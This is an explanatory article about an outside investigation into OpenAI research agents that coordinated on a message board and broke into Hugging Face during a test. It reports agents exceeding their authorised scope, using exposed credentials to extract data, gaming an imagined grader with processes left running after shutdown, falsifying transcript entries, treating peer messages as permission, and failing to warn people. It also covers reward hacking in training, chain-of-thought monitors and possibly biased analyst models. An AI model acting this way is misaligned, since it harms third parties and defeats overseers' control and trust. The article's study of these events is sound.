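About ten hours after the first note, another agent with the same task found the message board. It had a much larger budget, so the first agent shared all its notes with the new agent. The investigators call the new agent PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI asked them to remove part of its name. PHASEONE[big] wrote in its reasoning, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything", and it sent out hundreds of assignments.

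While PHASEONE[big] was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. It was an important coordinator, but it didn't run the whole group, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules for working together. A shared job had an owner, and anyone could post HOLD or VETO to stop an action. One agent needed to replace a missing file that belonged to an unresponsive teammate. It announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The teammate later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody replied.

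Some of these rules spread by copying. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox for its own messages, but no agent used it. About five hours later, a second agent independently did the same, and this time others copied the idea. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

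Most of the early shared projects were attempts to fool the grader that the agents imagined. Some required an agent to risk its own task. For example, an agent could leave a program running that would report how the grader worked after the agent had submitted its answer and shut down. The report would come too late to help that agent, and a mistake could ruin its submission. Agents that were about to run out of budget often volunteered, and others gave in to pressure. One that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

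Cooperation let the agents learn from experiments that ended one agent's run, but it also wasted a lot of effort. Several agents studied why their sandboxes sometimes restarted, announced patterns after seeing only a few cases, and persuaded others to change their plans. The restarts did not come when they had predicted. The agents never found a general way past the imaginary check during the period the investigators studied.

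### Why agents joined an attack they recognised as out of scope

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it found a way to get data out of the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part.

The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

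| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

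Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check this sorting closely, so the smaller differences may not mean much. Still, the sorting suggests that most agents joined to help with their own tasks, though many also worked for the group. The agents had little reason to expect Hugging Face to hold information about OpenAI's grader, and many wrote only that they vaguely hoped to find something useful.

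The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the intended weakness, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One gave this reason for going ahead: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents also sometimes treated messages from other agents as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because the user had asked it to break into a test program, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, writing "GO authorization arrived!" One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training agents to collaborate might explain why they followed such messages.

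A few agents refused to take part, and others rejected particular actions. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. The agents had already hacked the computer that would have sent the email. They seem to have kept some limits on how they treated people after giving up most limits on hacking computers.

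No agent warned a person. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. These agents' reasons for not warning anyone included that it wasn't their task and that there was no user to notify. OpenAI could give future agents a way to report problems, but that alone would probably not have stopped this attack, because so few agents considered reporting.

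Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test on 20 July.

### Reading what people could not

The investigators had two main sets of records. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of some 6,000 files that the agents had split up to send, and about 63,000 were separate messages. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

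If the average transcript had 3 million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one transcript and nearly a hundred working years to read them all. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. On the last two days, OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could process all that text in about ten minutes.

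The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of twelve sweeps, the model went through every transcript in pieces, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote a report. The investigators checked some of the passages themselves. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These pages were hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings.

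Even putting events in order took some reconstruction, because the transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each run. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to check the time and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw that it was 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, they would put step 120 at 10:10. They tested the method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn, and the typical error was 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours. The test somewhat understates the error, because known times tend to be close together. Regulators had struggled with trading records in different formats after the Flash Crash, and here too, better records, with an accurate time for every action, would have saved a lot of work.

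### Finding out what was missing

An investigator who gets records from the company under investigation needs to know whether they are complete. Wijk and colleagues tested this by picking messages from the board at random and having an AI agent search the transcripts for the point where each one was written. If no transcript showed a message being written, a transcript was missing.

On their second visit, in early August, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They sampled 100 messages, 15 of which were about the attack on Hugging Face, and could find the writers of only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and could trace a quarter of them. The selected transcripts clearly left out most of the activity, so OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them every transcript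 that matched a simple search for the message board.

They repeated the test with 100 new messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them. For another six, they identified the probable writer but not the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing. They could not identify the writer of the remaining message. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it.

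The first figure may be slightly too confident for a sample of 100. Suppose that 5% of the messages came from agents missing from the records. The chance of finding no more than one such message in the sample would be

$$0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.037$$

or about 4%. The sample is therefore good evidence for "over 95%" but not for much more than that. The test also starts from the board, so it can't reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the repository, and the investigators' own searches found only a little communication outside it.

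With fuller records, the investigators corrected some basic mistakes. Until the third visit, they had thought PHASEONE was the name of a stage in one of the agents' projects. They also found that the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small tests, but they can't rule out others that were harder to spot.

### Analysts that were copies of a suspect

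Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, analysed the evidence. The investigators first worried about ordinary errors. One copy left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

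The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as something harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators suspect the analysts may have made the agents look more honest, and perhaps more impressive and better organised, than they were.

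The most serious possibility was that the analysts had lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had already cooperated with other agents on work that it recognised as unwanted, and reading about such cooperation might have encouraged it to do so again. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident that they would have detected them.

These doubts affect some findings more than others. People can check a match between a message and a transcript by looking at both. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, is much less secure, because it depends on whether a model from the same group looked properly and reported what it found honestly. Findings that count against the agents are safer, because a sympathetic analyst would tend to leave them out. Repeating the sweeps with another company's model would have been a useful test, though OpenAI would have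 had to let a competitor's system read confidential transcripts.

The investigators also couldn't rerun the attack. Anthropic could edit the transcript of its own worst incident and see what Mythos 5 did next, but OpenAI had blocked access to the research model behind most of the attack and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. So the investigators could read an agent's stated reason for joining but couldn't change it to see whether the agent would still join.

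### Agents, tasks, training or company

The agents made choices. Copies of the same model read the same board and a few refused, so the situation did not force every agent to attack. But nobody can fine an agent or take it to court, and existing law may not easily fit OpenAI either. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who points out that hacking is a crime only when a person does it knowingly. OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

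The impossible tasks clearly contributed. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Part of this gap may exist because agents with unsolvable tasks ran for longer and had more time to find the board. An impossible task explains why an agent looked for another way to pass, but not why so many agents were willing to break into another company.

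Training is a better explanation for that. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating had sometimes earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got into the part of the system that held the original program, copied the program and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one training run, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. From May onwards, the research model had also trained while earlier agents were using a message board in the same repository.

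OpenAI had not intended to teach any of this. It wanted models that kept working on hard problems and cooperated well, and the reward was a proxy for that. But all the evidence about the training comes from OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to examine the training themselves.

People at OpenAI had also seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the repository as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the repository, and OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access. It rebuilt the repository and let the tests resume on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

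According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash did not realise that the board existed or that it mattered. As at Three Mile Island, some people in the organisation had information that did not reach those who needed it. OpenAI had also built monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but had not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, using ChatGPT's standing instructions and software cut the tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100.

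All these causes were probably necessary to some degree, and different people were responsible for each. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, though here nearly all of those people worked for one company. OpenAI trained the models, chose the test, decided which safeguards to leave off and received the warnings. Nobody there seems to have wanted the attack, but the company had several chances to prevent it.

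OpenAI has since changed some of these things. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. That could remove one cause of the attack, provided the models don't learn to call difficult tasks broken.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state considers the company's conduct a public nuisance, and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California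 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Bonta on fault: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

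OpenAI is right that the problem is common, as Anthropic's break-ins show, but that weakens the claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Two months before the attack, METR published a review of 44 incidents at several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from sandboxes. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents".

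OpenAI's best defence is that the attack combined familiar elements in a new way. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents going on the offensive without authorisation, and blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That explanation is plausible for the size of the attack, but less convincing for the message board and the unauthorised internet access, which staff had already seen.

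The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself has said that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says in its report that its own security alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it then contacted Hugging Face. Either way, OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had broken into another company.

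### What the investigators could not ask

Pressure for an outside investigation began soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

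The investigation that followed covered seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. These omitted questions matter most for deciding whether the company was at fault. OpenAI asked for one of the seven questions, whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, but it directed attention to the tasks, and the investigation did not examine the company's decisions.

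OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July, six days before agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. The company could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and commented on the report's emphasis and tone. The investigators took no payment, but they depended on OpenAI for the records, computing credit and permission to return.

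Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage others from inviting outsiders in. They said these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during the writing and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. They also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes, and they praised the company for sharing so much.

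The statement about removals is a useful safeguard, because readers would have known if the two sides had disagreed about something important. It protects less against softer wording. The investigation still had some value under these terms, because the investigators got better records by asking for them and published embarrassing findings. But a company that expects bad findings could offer narrower terms next time or invite nobody.

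METR had proposed something more ambitious in late July, before the investigation began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to record all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. The table compares the access METR asked for with the access the investigators had at OpenAI.

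| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, mostly as an analyst |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a bit over 90% of the activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| If possible, retrain without some of the data to see what changes | Out of scope |
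| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a shorter first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner, as the one at OpenAI did. A full investigation would require more from a company, which would have to keep a dangerous model available for experiments and let outsiders search valuable training data. The proposal also depends on companies agreeing to it. The regulators who investigated the Flash Crash had legal powers to obtain trading records, while METR and Redwood had an invitation. If California's case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over documents about the decisions that the investigators were not allowed to examine.
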